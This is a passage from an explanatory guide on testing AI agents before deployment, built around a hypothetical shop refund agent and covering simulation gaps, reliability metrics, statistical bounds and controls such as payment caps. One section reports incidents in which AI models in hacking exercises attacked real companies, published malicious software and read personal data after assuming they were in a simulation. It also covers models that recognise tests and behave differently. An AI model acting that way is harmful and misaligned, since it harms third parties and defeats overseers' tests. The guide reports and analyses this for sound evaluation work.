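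More capable models did not reliably simulate customers more realistically. When Zhou and colleagues instructed one simulator to copy the habits they had found in people, some features improved, but its overall resemblance to people fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. The human results are also limited because the participants in both studies were playing a role. Someone whose own kettle is broken, or who is trying to cheat the shop, may act differently.

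### Imitated tools

Testers can't let a trial agent issue real refunds, so they need a substitute for the payment service. A cheap option is to have a language model make up the tool's replies. *EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) measured how well this works on 400 tool calls from 167 software environments. Seven models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, were given the tool's code, the call and the data stored before it, and had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the data. The researchers had already obtained the right answers by running the real code.

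The models got the resulting data right at least 99 percent of the time when a call changed nothing, but only 10 to 23 percent of the time when it changed something. For calls that made five changes, no model exceeded 4 percent. These mistakes often didn't show in the replies. On calls with three or more changes, four of the models gave exactly the right reply in 50 to 64 percent of the cases where they got the data wrong.

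An imitation payment service could return "refund issued" without reducing the amount still refundable on the order. If the agent looked up the order again, it would find the full amount available, so a test for double refunds would be meaningless.

The scoring was strict. One wrong field counted as a failure, and some fields, such as clock times, were impossible to predict without running the code. The models also answered without extended reasoning. Even so, the shop would do better to run the payment service's real code on a copy of its database.

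### Clean data and missing situations

Test data tends to be tidier than live data. *AgentGym2* (Xi, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models on 437 tasks in search, data analysis and tool use, and compared two of the models on tidy and untidy versions of some tasks. In one group of tasks, the tidy version gave the agent the key information directly, while the untidy version left it in files among irrelevant material. GPT-5's success rate fell from 61.7 percent on the tidy version to 49.6 percent on the untidy one, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 33.3 to 18.7 percent. False details of the kind that people misremember reduced GPT-5's rate from about 48 to 41 percent. Both models date from 2025 and newer ones are stronger, so the drops are more informative than the success rates themselves.

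A shop that tests its agent only in English would miss errors caused by requests in other languages. Liu, Chen and colleagues cite a study in which GPT-5's error rate when calling tools rose from 13.5 percent with English requests to 28.5 percent with Chinese ones. Models often interpreted the request correctly and chose the right tool, but filled in its fields in the customer's language, which the tool did not accept.

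Basing tests on real work can make them more realistic. In *AlphaEval*, Lu, Xu and colleagues (2026) turned requirements from seven companies into 94 tasks, keeping the vague instructions and scattered documents. They tested 14 combinations of six models and four commercial agent products. The best combination, Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code, scored 64.41 out of 100. The same model scored 53.45 in another product, Codex. A published score for the shop's model is therefore weak evidence of how well the shop's agent will perform, because the agent surrounds that model with different software.

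Lu and colleagues also surveyed 27 companies with AI products, and 63 percent reported low confidence that model updates improved those products. Tests built from real tasks go out of date too, as a business's needs and standards change, so a company has to keep renewing them.

Some situations never occur in the test. If the stand-in payment service always answers promptly, the shop won't learn what its agent does when a refund goes through but the confirmation never arrives. In the formula, E_test gives a missing confirmation a probability of zero, so no number of test runs will produce one. An agent that reacted by sending the refund again would pay the customer twice. If confirmations went missing in one live case in 1,000, such an agent would make about two double payments a day.

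### Faulty scoring

A tester also needs a rule for deciding which runs failed. *Measurement Without Validity* (Caban, 2026) cites a review of ten popular agent tests that found flawed tasks in seven and flawed scoring in seven. In one test, an agent that did nothing passed 38 percent of the airline booking tasks. An agent can pass by doing nothing whenever the correct outcome is to leave the database unchanged. The refund agent's tests need such cases, because the agent should refuse forbidden refunds, but the shop also needs to include cases in which doing nothing is wrong.

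Zhou and colleagues asked participants whether the agent had done its job, and compared their answers with τ-bench's automatic scores. Participants considered 70.6 percent of the runs with failing scores to be successes, and 33 percent of the runs with passing scores to be failures or only partial successes. The participants weren't necessarily right, because customers can also be pleased with refunds that the policy forbids.

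Caban suggests that errors from tasks, simulation and scoring multiply. If the three stages keep 70, 80 and 75 percent of a test's validity, 42 percent is left. Caban offers this as a rough guide, and could not estimate the scoring figure for any of the tests examined.

### Agents that suspect a test

A model may notice clues that it is being tested and act differently. *EvalDetectBench* (2026), a set of tests for the ability to notice such clues whose authors include UK government researchers, describes two ways this can mislead a tester. The model may behave well because it is being tested, or badly because it has worked out that its actions in a simulation have no consequences.

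The trajectory formula covers this, because the clues are part of the history h_t. But if every simulated customer writes in a way that no real customer does, the two environments have no responses in common. Then e is 100 percent, and the bound from the test puts no limit on the live failure rate.

Several teams reported in 2024 and 2025 that models can recognise tests. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) describes eight experiments that repeated and extended this work on 37 open models. Rewriting the prompts did not remove the signs that a model had recognised a test, and intervening in the model's internal calculations could strengthen or weaken those signs. The researchers conclude that there are several kinds of awareness, and that a safety claim based on a test can mislead unless it specifies which kind the tester measured.

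*Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) describes a simple classifier trained on the internal activity of six models. Given one test prompt and one prompt from ordinary use, the classifier could tell which was which more than 70 percent of the time in every model, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The models therefore carry information about whether they are in a test, but this result alone doesn't show that they use it when choosing an action.

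One way to remove the clues is to build the test from real use. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, researchers at OpenAI take past conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off at a certain point, and have the new model write the next reply. They then count the bad replies. Models showed awareness of being tested about as often in these replays as in live use, which was not true of traditional tests.

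The Decoder's *OpenAI researchers want to predict how often AI models will fail* describes a study of about 1.3 million conversations with four models in the GPT-5 series, from August 2025 to March 2026. For GPT-5.4, the researchers fixed their forecasts before they looked at any data from live use. When the rate of a misbehaviour changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the forecast direction was right 92 percent of the time. The median error was a factor of 1.5, so half of the forecasts were off by more than that. Forecasts of this quality can separate common faults from rare ones. They are less helpful to a shop that allows a failure rate of 0.1 percent and has a forecast of 0.08 percent, because an error of that size could mean an actual rate of 0.12 percent.

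Outside testers usually can't use users' conversations, because AI companies keep them private. OpenAI has tried WildChat, a public collection of conversations, as a substitute.

### Models that took real systems for a simulation

Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which its Claude models broke into real organisations' systems during tests. The company had told the models they were in a simulation.

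After OpenAI disclosed on 21 July that several of its models had escaped a test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, Anthropic searched its own test runs for similar cases. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July, reports three incidents from a review of 141,006 runs. In August, Anthropic found a fourth, dating from January, that its first search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found no others as serious. The four incidents involved four models and seven runs.

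Every run was a "capture the flag" exercise, in which a model has to break into a machine in a fictional scenario and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic uses these exercises to measure hacking ability, so it ran the models without the safeguards that normally block such work. The models were told in their instructions that there was no internet access. But the machines were connected to the internet because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the outside partner that supplied the environment. The instructions also set no limits on where a model could look.

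Claude Opus 4.7 came across a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target and attacked it in four runs. It took user data and, in the run Anthropic studied most closely, deleted a user's account. The model recognised that the company was real but assumed it was part of the exercise.

Claude Mythos 5 published harmful software on PyPI, the public site from which programmers install most Python packages. Fifteen outside systems installed it before PyPI removed it within the hour, and the model went on to enter a security company's database. Early in the run, the model had written that doing this on the real internet would not be acceptable. It then concluded that the internet it was using was simulated, and maintained this even as contrary evidence accumulated.

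An internal research model broke into another company's system and stopped after realising that its target was real. The fourth model, an early version of Claude Opus 4.6, accidentally made its own target unreachable. It tried to end the exercise, but the command didn't work. During the run, it tried to give up seven more times, and it also entered a third party's system and read one person's personal information.

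The UK AI Security Institute reported another incident, with a different cause, on 4 August. According to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), the Institute's testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model used it to take unauthorised actions.

In July, Anthropic considered its three incidents closer to an operational failure than to a failure of alignment (roughly, how well a model's conduct matches what its developers intend). It thought the models had acted on a false belief that the test had given them. In September, after closer study, Anthropic changed its mind and said it should not have made such strong claims based only on what the models wrote about their beliefs. It now faulted the models for biased reasoning, in which a model interprets evidence in whatever way justifies carrying on, and for recklessness, a willingness to risk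 harm to finish a task.

The evidence on Mythos 5 is fairly strong. Anthropic showed separate copies of the model each tool result from the incident in isolation, and the copies judged that 79 percent of the results came from real systems. During the incident, the model clearly reached that conclusion for about 1 percent of them.

Anthropic also restarted the run from earlier points with altered results. At one point, when the results gave stronger signs of a real system, the model acknowledged that its target might be real in about 88 percent of restarts, up from about 11 percent. Yet it went ahead about as often as before, in roughly 45 percent of restarts. Only an explicit statement that the machine was on the public internet stopped it from publishing the software by its original route.

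Further proof that the company was real had almost no effect on Opus 4.7, but a notice that access was not permitted reduced the share of restarts in which it touched the company's system from about 69 to 23 percent. An explicit prohibition from the operator reduced the share to zero.

The timing of an instruction also mattered. When Anthropic reminded Mythos 5 to stay within the exercise, the model stopped 90 percent of the time if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but only 40 percent of the time if it had taken three more turns since. A short test of whether a model follows instructions would not detect that decline.

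Anthropic found no sign that the models had pursued goals of their own or hidden their actions, and it considers such behaviour unlikely when nobody has asked for an attack. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, is to investigate independently. However, some evidence suggests that the problem extends beyond security exercises. In simulated coding tasks that a model could complete only by probing or crossing the limits of its test environment, Mythos 5 tried to cross them in 59 percent of runs, while the newer Mythos 5.1 never did.

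Anthropic's tests before release had not revealed any of this because none included a security exercise with mixed signs of simulation and reality and no permitted solution. In a test the company has since built with these features, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82 percent of runs, compared with 31 percent for Claude Opus 5 and 33 percent for Mythos 5.1. But these models did severe harm only when they had concluded that something about the situation was fake, which was true in this test. The test software also tried to provoke bad behaviour. Anthropic therefore warns against treating the percentages as rates for ordinary use.

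If the shop tells the refund agent in its test instructions that no real money will move, it is testing a different configuration from the one it will release, and the agent may act more recklessly in the test. The shop also has to check that what it tells the agent is true, because a test agent connected to the real payment service would make real payments.

### Four ways to get closer to live conditions

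| Method | Where the responses come from | What it leaves untested |
|---|---|---|
| Replay | Records of past cases | What happens after the new agent does something the old one didn't |
| Fault injection | Test tools that fail on purpose | Faults that nobody thought of, and how often real ones occur |
| Shadow running | Live systems, but the agent can only read | How customers and systems react to the agent's actions |
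| Limited live trial | Real customers and systems | Rare events, other seasons, full volume and a fuller memory |

Replay gives the agent a real history only until the agent departs from the record. If the old agent paid a customer for a broken teapot and the new one asks for a photo, the record does not contain the customer's answer, so the tester has to stop there or make up the rest. Anthropic faced a related limit when it placed newer models at decisive points in the incident transcripts and let each take a single turn. The newer models generally held back more often than the original models had, but they were continuing another model's work, and Anthropic cautions that one turn does not reliably indicate how a model would act over a whole run.

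In fault injection, testers deliberately make tools fail. Liu, Chen and colleagues recommend injecting timeouts, incomplete replies and errors that force the agent to try again. The shop could have its test payment service accept a refund and then drop the connection, to see whether the agent checks that the refund went through or sends it again. Because the fault is far more common in these tests than in live use, the shop has to scale the result down. If the agent refunds twice in 20 percent of these tests and the fault occurs in one live case in 1,000, the shop should expect about 0.4 double refunds a day. This estimate will be wrong if the shop has misjudged how often the fault occurs in live use.

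In shadow running, the agent works on live cases and can look up real orders, but software records its refunds and emails instead of issuing or sending them. Staff deal with the customer and later compare their decisions with the agent's. The opening messages and order data are real, which avoids many of the problems with simulated customers and tidy data. However, the customer replies to the staff's email, not the agent's, so after the first exchange the conversation no longer follows from what the agent wrote. The agent may also detect that its refunds never appear in the order record, which is a clue that it is being tested.

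A limited live trial lets the agent act on a small random share of real cases. The live environment responds to those actions, so the only remaining difference is between the trial and later operation. With 1 percent of the shop's work, the agent would handle 20 cases a day. A fault that affects one case in 10,000 would then appear about once in 500 days, compared with once every five days at full volume. Dishonest customers also have little reason to study an agent they will rarely meet, and may start only after the full release.

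### Why simulation is still useful

Simulation is still useful despite these gaps, because a shop can use it to find failures as well as to estimate the live failure rate. One run can be enough to find a failure. If the agent pays a forbidden refund in a simulation after a series of responses that could also occur in live use, the shop can fix the fault before losing any money, without knowing how closely the simulation matches reality overall. Simulation is also the only sensible place to try situations that would harm real customers.

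Simulation is also useful for comparing versions. When the shop runs an old and a new agent on the same cases with the same simulated customers, many of the simulation's errors affect both and largely cancel out. The bound does not guarantee this, and in the worst case the error doubles because each version's failure rate may be off by T times e in opposite directions. This could happen if the new version coped especially well with overly polite customers. Zhou and colleagues therefore recommend comparing agents broadly with simulators, then repeating a smaller, varied set of tasks with people to check whether the ranking holds.

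The simulated customer also has to stay the same between tests. In the study by Seshadri and colleagues, replacing Claude Sonnet 3.7 with Sonnet 4.5 as the customer raised the success rate by nearly nine points. A tester who overlooked the change could have mistaken this for an improvement in the agent. Small differences in results call for caution even when the set-up is fixed. Anthropic is confident from its simulated exercises that Mythos 5 behaved worse than its other production models, but has reservations about using the exercises to rank the models more finely.

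The shop could cite a simulation in its assurance case as evidence that a new version makes fewer forbidden refunds than the old one on the same test cases. But it would need results from real customers to claim that the new version makes fewer than one forbidden refund per 1,000 live cases.

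## How many test runs a claim about an agent needs

To claim that the refund agent makes fewer than one forbidden refund per 1,000 cases, the shop needs to check about 3,000 cases in a row without finding one. For a limit of 1 in 100,000, it needs to check about 300,000 cases. These figures assume that the test cases are a fair sample of live ones, that they are independent (the result of one doesn't affect the chances in another), and that the agent stays the same throughout.

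### Small errors over many steps

Suppose the refund agent gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and one wrong step spoils the case. With 15 steps, the chance of a fully correct case is

0.99^15 = 0.86

The agent would then mishandle 14 percent of its cases, or about 280 a day. To get 99 percent of cases right, it would need to get about 99.93 percent of steps right.

This multiplication works only if errors at different steps are independent, and often they aren't. An agent may notice a mistake and repair it, or misread an order at the start and get every later step wrong. Errors may also cluster in difficult cases. If 95 percent of cases never go wrong, and each step in the other 5 percent fails 20 percent of the time, the average error rate per step is still 1 percent, but about 95 percent of cases succeed.

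Clustering is a problem when the shop relies on two safeguards not failing together. If the agent and an AI reviewer each miss 1 percent of forbidden refunds independently, both miss 1 in 10,000, but if they miss the same ones, both miss 1 in 100. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, cite experiments in which agents built on the same model often failed together, so multiplying their separate failure rates gave the wrong joint failure rate.

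### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

Testers who run a task several times can ask how often the agent succeeds on at least one of k tries, known as pass@k, or on all k tries, known as pass^k. If the agent succeeded in c of n runs, the usual estimates are

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

pass^k = C(c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs from n. In an example from *AgentWorld* (2026), an agent succeeds in 8 of 10 runs. For k = 8, pass@k is 100 percent and pass^k is 2.2 percent. The second estimate is very unstable, since one more success would have raised it to 20 percent, so testers need many more runs than k.

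Pass@k suits a programmer who can check five attempts and keep the best. The refund agent gets one attempt at each case, and its payments are hard to take back, so the shop should care more about pass^k. The choice of measure can reverse a ranking. In *ExpertCrowd-SWE* (2026), a test of coding agents, Claude Opus 5.5 earned full marks at least once in five runs on 47 tasks, while GPT-6 Astra did so on 36. But Opus earned full marks in all five runs on only 9 tasks, compared with Astra's 15.

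In *One Success Isn't Reliability*, Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) ran models 20 times on each of 507 simulated business tasks, including refunds. Software checked the final records for wrong, missing or extra changes. *FinancialAuditBench* (2026), *OpenGameEval* (2026) and *cua-speedrun* (2026) give similar figures for auditing, game programming and operating a computer.

| Tasks | Model | Success on one try | Success on every try |
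|---|---|---|---|
| Business (Li, Ko and colleagues) | Claude Opus 5 | 66.5% | 47.5% of 20 tries |
| Business | Kimi-K3 | 57.4% | 17.6% of 20 tries |
| Business | Qwen3.8-27B | 51.7% | 10.9% of 20 tries |
| Auditing (*FinancialAuditBench*) | Claude Opus 5.5 | 69% | 44% of 8 tries |
| Auditing | GPT-6 Astra | 44% | 13% of 8 tries |
| Game programming (*OpenGameEval*) | Claude Fable 5 | 65.5% | 48.8% of 5 tries |
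| Computer use (*cua-speedrun*) | GPT-6 Astra | 87.2% | 84% of 5 tries |

The last column gives the share of tasks on which every try succeeded. If Claude Opus 5 had a 66.5 percent chance of success on every business task, it would pass all 20 runs on about 0.03 percent of them. It actually passed all 20 on 47.5 percent, because it nearly always succeeds on some tasks and nearly always fails on others. Kimi-K3 is nine points behind on one try but 30 points behind on all 20, so more of its failures are unpredictable.

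None of these figures measures how often an agent makes a forbidden refund. Most failed runs in the business tasks failed because the agent could not recover from a tool error or a failed lookup. Li, Ko and colleagues attributed only 2.0 percent of Claude Opus 5's failures, or about 0.7 percent of all its runs, mainly to a wrong change in the records. The shop therefore has to count forbidden refunds separately from unfinished cases.

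### Whether reliability has risen with accuracy

Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, propose twelve measures that average accuracy can hide. They sort them into four groups, each with a score from 0 to 1:

- Consistency is the average of three scores for repeated runs. The score for outcomes averages (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of successful runs. It is 1 if the agent always succeeds or always fails, 0.36 if it succeeds in four of five runs, and 0 at an even split. A second score compares the kinds and order of actions. The third is exp(−CV), where CV is the standard deviation of resources such as time and money, divided by their mean.
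- Robustness averages three ratios of accuracy under changed conditions to normal accuracy, with each ratio capped at 1. The changes are tool faults, altered data formats and reworded instructions.
- Predictability is 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the agent's stated confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure.
- Safety is 1 minus the chance of breaking a rule times the average severity of a breach. A low-severity breach counts as 0.25, a medium one as 0.5 and a high one as 1.

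The overall reliability score is the average of the first three groups.

Rabanser and colleagues tested 15 models that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic released between early 2024 and mid-2026. Each model attempted 165 general research tasks from GAIA and 26 airline service tasks from τ-bench, and repeated each task until it had done it five times. The researchers concluded that two years of large gains in accuracy had brought only small gains in reliability.

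Reliability rose with accuracy, but some measures of it rose much more than others. Across the 15 agents in the table in Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which the same team maintains, the correlation between reliability and accuracy works out at about 0.92. From the least accurate agent (16.7 percent) to the most accurate (80.0 percent), predictability rises from 0.43 to 0.81, but consistency rises only from 0.72 to 0.77 and robustness from 0.92 to 0.97. The gain in predictability is partly automatic, because an agent that always stated full confidence would get a predictability score equal to its accuracy.

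An agent can also get a high consistency score by failing consistently. According to Princeton's pages *Claude 3 Haiku* and *GPT-5.2*, Claude 3 Haiku solved 20.5 percent of the airline tasks and scored 0.76 for consistency of outcomes, while GPT-5.2 solved 60.3 percent and scored 0.80. These scores use a corrected formula because the first version, from February 2026, gave zero to every task with mixed results.

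GPT-5.5, one of the newest models in the study, scored 0.79 and 0.89 for reliability on the two tests, according to Princeton's page *Agent: GPT-5.5*. Neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor on GAIA, though there were small improvements on the airline tasks. The study does not cover GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5, and two sets of tasks are a narrow basis for a general trend. The researchers turned off deliberate randomness in the models that allow this, which may make those models look more consistent than they are in normal use.

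*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) recommends reporting such measures separately and setting a minimum for each before the runs begin. For the refund agent, the most important minimum concerns rule-breaking, which is rare, and five runs of each of 26 tasks are far too few to measure how often it happens. Even if all 130 runs were independent and none broke a rule, the true rate could be 2.3 percent, or 46 cases a day.

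### What a clean record proves

If an agent makes a forbidden refund with probability p in each case, the chance of n independent cases without one is (1 − p)^n. The 95 percent upper limit is the largest p that would still produce such a record at least 5 percent of the time:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0.

| Limit on forbidden refunds | At the limit, the shop would make | Clean cases needed | Days of live cases |
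|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 20 a day | 300 | 0.15 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 2 a day | 3,000 | 1.5 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1 every 5 days | 30,000 | 15 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 every 50 days | 300,000 | 150 |

The 95 percent means that an agent at or above the limit will pass the test at most 5 percent of the time. An agent that passes doesn't necessarily have a 95 percent chance of being below the limit.

A good agent can also fail the test. To have a 90 percent chance of handling 3,000 cases without a forbidden refund, its true rate of forbidden refunds has to be about 28 times lower than the limit of 1 in 1,000 that the test establishes. A shop can plan in advance to tolerate one forbidden refund, but then it needs about 4,700 cases to support the same limit.

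Someone also has to check every case correctly. If the checkers notice only 80 percent of forbidden refunds, 3,000 apparently clean cases support an upper limit of 1.25 forbidden refunds per 1,000 cases.

Even when the risk per attempt is low, it adds up if a person keeps trying. At 1 in 1,000 per attempt, a fraudster with 100 independent attempts has a 9.5 percent chance of getting at least one forbidden refund. If each attempt builds on the last, the risk can grow much faster. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calculates this for a dangerous four-step task, where an agent failed each step in ten out of ten tests. With 97.5 percent confidence, those results put the agent's chance of completing the task below 1 percent for up to 169 attempts if every failure sends it back to the start, but for only 10 attempts if it keeps its progress.

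### When the calculation breaks down

Repeating the same cases adds less evidence than running new ones. *A Trust Layer for Agent Evaluation* (2026) reports that for a Claude Sonnet model, 78 percent of the variation in results came from differences between tasks and the rest from differences between runs of the same task. Suppose the shop reaches 3,000 runs by repeating 300 cases ten times. A standard correction divides the number of runs by 1 + (10 − 1) × 0.78, or about 8, which leaves the equivalent of 374 independent runs. The upper limit becomes 0.8 percent, or 16 forbidden refunds a day. This correction is only a rough guide for rare failures, which may be correlated differently across repeated runs.

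New cases can be correlated too. If the shop runs all 3,000 in one quiet week, none of them will show what the agent does during a courier strike.

The calculation also depends on the operating profile, which is the mix of tasks and conditions the agent meets in real use and how often each occurs. Suppose damage claims without a photo make up 1 percent of the test, or 30 of the 3,000 cases. If none of the 30 leads to a forbidden refund, the failure rate for such claims could still be as high as 9.5 percent. At that rate, if customers learn to leave out the photo and these claims grow to 10 percent of live cases, the agent could make 19 forbidden refunds a day on them alone.

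Changing the configuration midway through testing splits the evidence. If the supplier replaces the model after 2,000 clean cases, the remaining 1,000 can only support a limit of 3 in 1,000 for the new version, or six forbidden refunds a day. The shop can combine the two batches only if it assumes that the change didn't make the agent worse.

Because every saved note also changes the configuration, the 300,000 live cases would cover 300,000 slightly different agents. If none of the cases failed, that would put an upper bound on the average failure rate over those 150 days, but not on the rate on day 151, which a note saved on day 150 could raise.

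### Getting more from fewer runs

A Bayesian estimate combines the new test with a prior, which is what the shop believed about the failure rate beforehand. In a simple version, the prior counts as m earlier clean cases, and the upper limit falls from about 3/n to about 3/(m + n). Suppose an older version of the agent handled 297,000 cases without a forbidden refund. If each of those cases counts as much as a new one, another 3,000 clean cases would support a limit of 1 in 100,000. If each counts as a tenth of a new one, the limit is only about 1 in 11,000. The result therefore depends heavily on how similar the two agents are, which the new test can't establish by itself.

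Targeted testing concentrates on the cases most likely to fail. Suppose forbidden refunds happen only in damage claims without a photo, and these are 1 percent of live cases. Then 3,000 clean runs on such cases put an upper bound of 1 in 1,000 on their failure rate, and 1 in 100,000 on the overall rate. This takes 297,000 fewer runs than testing on random live cases would, but it assumes that the shop knows where the failures are and how common those cases will be. A failure in another kind of case would make the claim about the overall rate false.

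A safer version keeps testing all kinds of cases but chooses some more often than others. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (Li, Hays and colleagues, 2026) corrects for the uneven selection by weighting each failure by the case's live frequency divided by its test frequency. If claims without a photo are 1 percent of live cases and 50 percent of tests, each failure on such a claim counts as one-fiftieth of a failure. The failures no longer all have to be in one kind of case, but the tester still has to know the live frequencies.

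Near-failures can provide information when failures are too rare to observe. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025) measures how likely a model is to produce a bad output for each test query, even when that chance is tiny. It then fits a curve to the highest of these chances and extends it to the much larger number of queries in live use. For the refund agent, the shop could estimate how likely the agent is to skip the policy check in each test case and project the highest probability it should expect among 300,000 cases. The projection assumes that the test contains enough extreme cases and that the trend continues beyond them. It would miss a failure with a different cause, such as a second payment after a lost confirmation.

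Sequential tests let the shop check results every day and stop as soon as it has enough evidence. The 3/n limit still holds with daily checks if the shop counts from the first case and stops at the first failure. It fails if the shop restarts its count after every forbidden refund and waits for 3,000 clean cases in a row. An agent that makes a forbidden refund in 1 of every 1,000 cases will produce such a streak after about 19,000 cases on average, which is less than ten days of live work.

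Li, Hays and colleagues use a method that works like a series of bets. Applied to forbidden refunds, an imaginary gambler starts with one dollar and bets that their rate is below a limit u. After each case, the gambler's money changes by a factor of

1 + λ(u − y)

where y is 1 for a forbidden refund and 0 otherwise, and λ is the size of the bet, from 0 to 1. If the true rate is u or more, the gambler can't expect to gain, and the chance of ever reaching 20 dollars is at most 5 percent. The shop can therefore check daily and stop when the money reaches 20 dollars.

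With u at 1 in 1,000 and the largest bet, the gambler reaches the target after about 3,000 clean cases, but loses 99.9 percent of the money on a single forbidden refund and needs about 6,900 more clean cases to win it back. With λ at 0.5, the gambler needs about 6,000 cases to reach the target on a clean record, but each forbidden refund adds only about 1,400. Li, Hays and colleagues avoid choosing one bet by averaging over many bet sizes and starting times.

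Their own target is the chance that the next run will contain a kind of failure nobody has seen before. They tried the method on about 5,000 real sessions of coding agents, with 538 categories of failure. Establishing that this chance was below 10 percent took an average of 3,045 sessions. Using an AI judge and checking only some of its decisions reduced the number of sessions that needed a reliable label to 896, but raised the total to 8,943. The method solves the problem of repeated checking, but it doesn't cover an agent that changes, because it assumes independent cases from a fixed operating profile.

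### Rare failures that do most of the harm

A failure rate counts all failures equally, whatever they cost. Suppose the refund agent makes two forbidden 60-dollar refunds a day, costing the shop 120 dollars. Suppose it also has a loophole that appears in 1 of 100,000 cases, or once every 50 days. Each time, the customer who finds it posts it online, and 1,000 people use it to get 200 dollars each before the shop reacts. The loophole then costs an average of 4,000 dollars a day, about 33 times as much as the more common failure. A test of 3,000 cases has only a 3 percent chance of finding it.

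Severity weights help only if they reflect actual differences in harm. The safety formula of Rabanser and colleagues gives the same score, 0.99, to an agent with low-severity breaches in 4 percent of cases and one with high-severity breaches in 1 percent. A serious breach therefore counts four times as much as a minor one, but the loophole costs more than 3,000 times as much as a single forbidden refund. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide rare disasters.

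Aviation regulators set a target of no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. By the 3/n rule, showing this through testing alone would take three billion flight hours without a catastrophe. The shop has the same problem on a smaller scale, but it can limit the damage without measuring how often the loophole occurs. If the payment service capped total refunds at 10,000 dollars a day, the shop could lose no more than that per day through the loophole, and it could test the cap before the agent went live.

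## Controls that can be evidenced before deployment

A cap on refunds works the same way whatever the refund agent does, so the shop can test it before the agent handles live cases. In general, the less a control's effect depends on the agent's choice of actions or on its environment, the more fully the shop can show before deployment that the control works. This is deployment evidence, which can be complete before the agent goes live, whereas operating evidence exists only once the agent has worked in its real environment for a time.

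### A payment cap and an instruction

Suppose the bank's payment interface rejects any refund above 200 dollars. The claim that no single refund exceeds 200 dollars then holds whatever the agent chooses, whatever customers write and whatever the order records contain. To test the claim, the shop can send amounts directly to the interface. It doesn't need to sample cases, estimate a failure rate or run the agent. At ten requests a second, it could try every amount in cents up to 1,000 dollars in under three hours. It should also try negative amounts and other currencies, because an interface that compares only the number would pay out 200 pounds, which is worth more than 200 dollars. The bank is part of the environment too, so the claim still relies on the bank leaving the cap in place.

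Now suppose the shop only writes "never refund more than 200 dollars" in the agent's instructions. The agent becomes less likely to request a 201-dollar refund, but the interface will pay it if the agent does. The size of the reduction depends on the model, the case and everything the agent has read so far. Anthropic's reminder to Mythos 5, for example, lost much of its effect within three turns. The shop's only evidence that the instruction works is a count of how often the agent followed it across runs, and the shop has to start counting again when the model changes.

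Many claims fall between these two, including the shop's top claim that the agent pays no forbidden refund. Ordinary software can check whether the order exists, whether the shop has already refunded it and whether the customer attached a photo, but not whether the photo shows the customer's own kettle. The shop can therefore have deployment evidence for part of the claim but not the rest.

Six kinds of control largely pass the test:

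| Control | Evidence that suffices | What has to stay true |
|---|---|---|
| Minimal permissions | Inspection of the list, and attempts at calls that aren't on it | Each tool does only what its description says |
| Short-lived credentials | Attempts with an expired credential and with one for another order | Every service checks them, and the agent can't issue its own |
| Isolation | Attempts to reach outside addresses and other customers' data | Nobody opens a new route |
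| Spending and rate limits | Exhaustive tests of amounts, simultaneous requests, and a proof about the total | Every payment goes through the same counter |
| Fixed rules at each tool call | Exhaustive tests, or a proof by software | Every call passes through the checker, which sees the call's real target |
| Restoration of earlier states | Deliberate damage to a copy, followed by a restore | Backups continue, and the agent can't alter them |

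### Permissions and credentials

In May 2026, the US cybersecurity agency CISA (2026) and its partners in four allied countries advised organisations not to give agents broad or unrestricted access, especially to sensitive data or critical systems. This follows the principle of least privilege, which gives a program only the access its task needs. Noyan explains in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents* that the principle suits agents because nobody can misuse a credential the agent doesn't have, however the agent reasons. For example, an email can't persuade the refund agent to change a customer's bank details if the agent has no means of changing them.

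Agents often use permissions they don't need. *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning* (2026) cites a test with 544 scenarios in which 6 of 11 agents chose an unnecessarily powerful tool more than 30 percent of the time. *Task-Conditioned Least-Privilege Learning for Executable Terminal and MCP Agents* (2026) describes another test that found substantial over-privilege across ten leading models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7.

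A list of permitted tools controls only part of what an agent can do. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes five levels at which to restrict an agent: the tools it can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the details of the call, the data that comes back, and the authority it passes to other agents. The refund agent could have the refund tool but only for the order in the current case, see order records without card numbers, and pass no payment rights to an agent that translates emails. *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization* (2026) audited several common frameworks for building agents and found that they restrict which tools an agent gets but don't, by default, check whether each call is authorised. *Beyond OAuth* (2026) finds a similar gap in OAuth, the standard that lets an app use someone's account without their password. An OAuth permission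 covers a type of operation, such as issuing refunds, even if the task requires only a 60-dollar refund on one order.

A tester can look for unnecessary permissions by removing them one at a time. *Aletheia* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2026) does this for coding agents, whose permissions may come from rule files that an attacker has altered. The software removes one permission, reruns the task in a restricted environment, and flags the permission as unnecessary if the result still passes its tests. The finding applies only to the tasks tested. A permission that the refund agent needs only during a courier strike would look unnecessary in an ordinary week. Two permissions that can replace each other would also both look unnecessary, even though removing both would stop the work.

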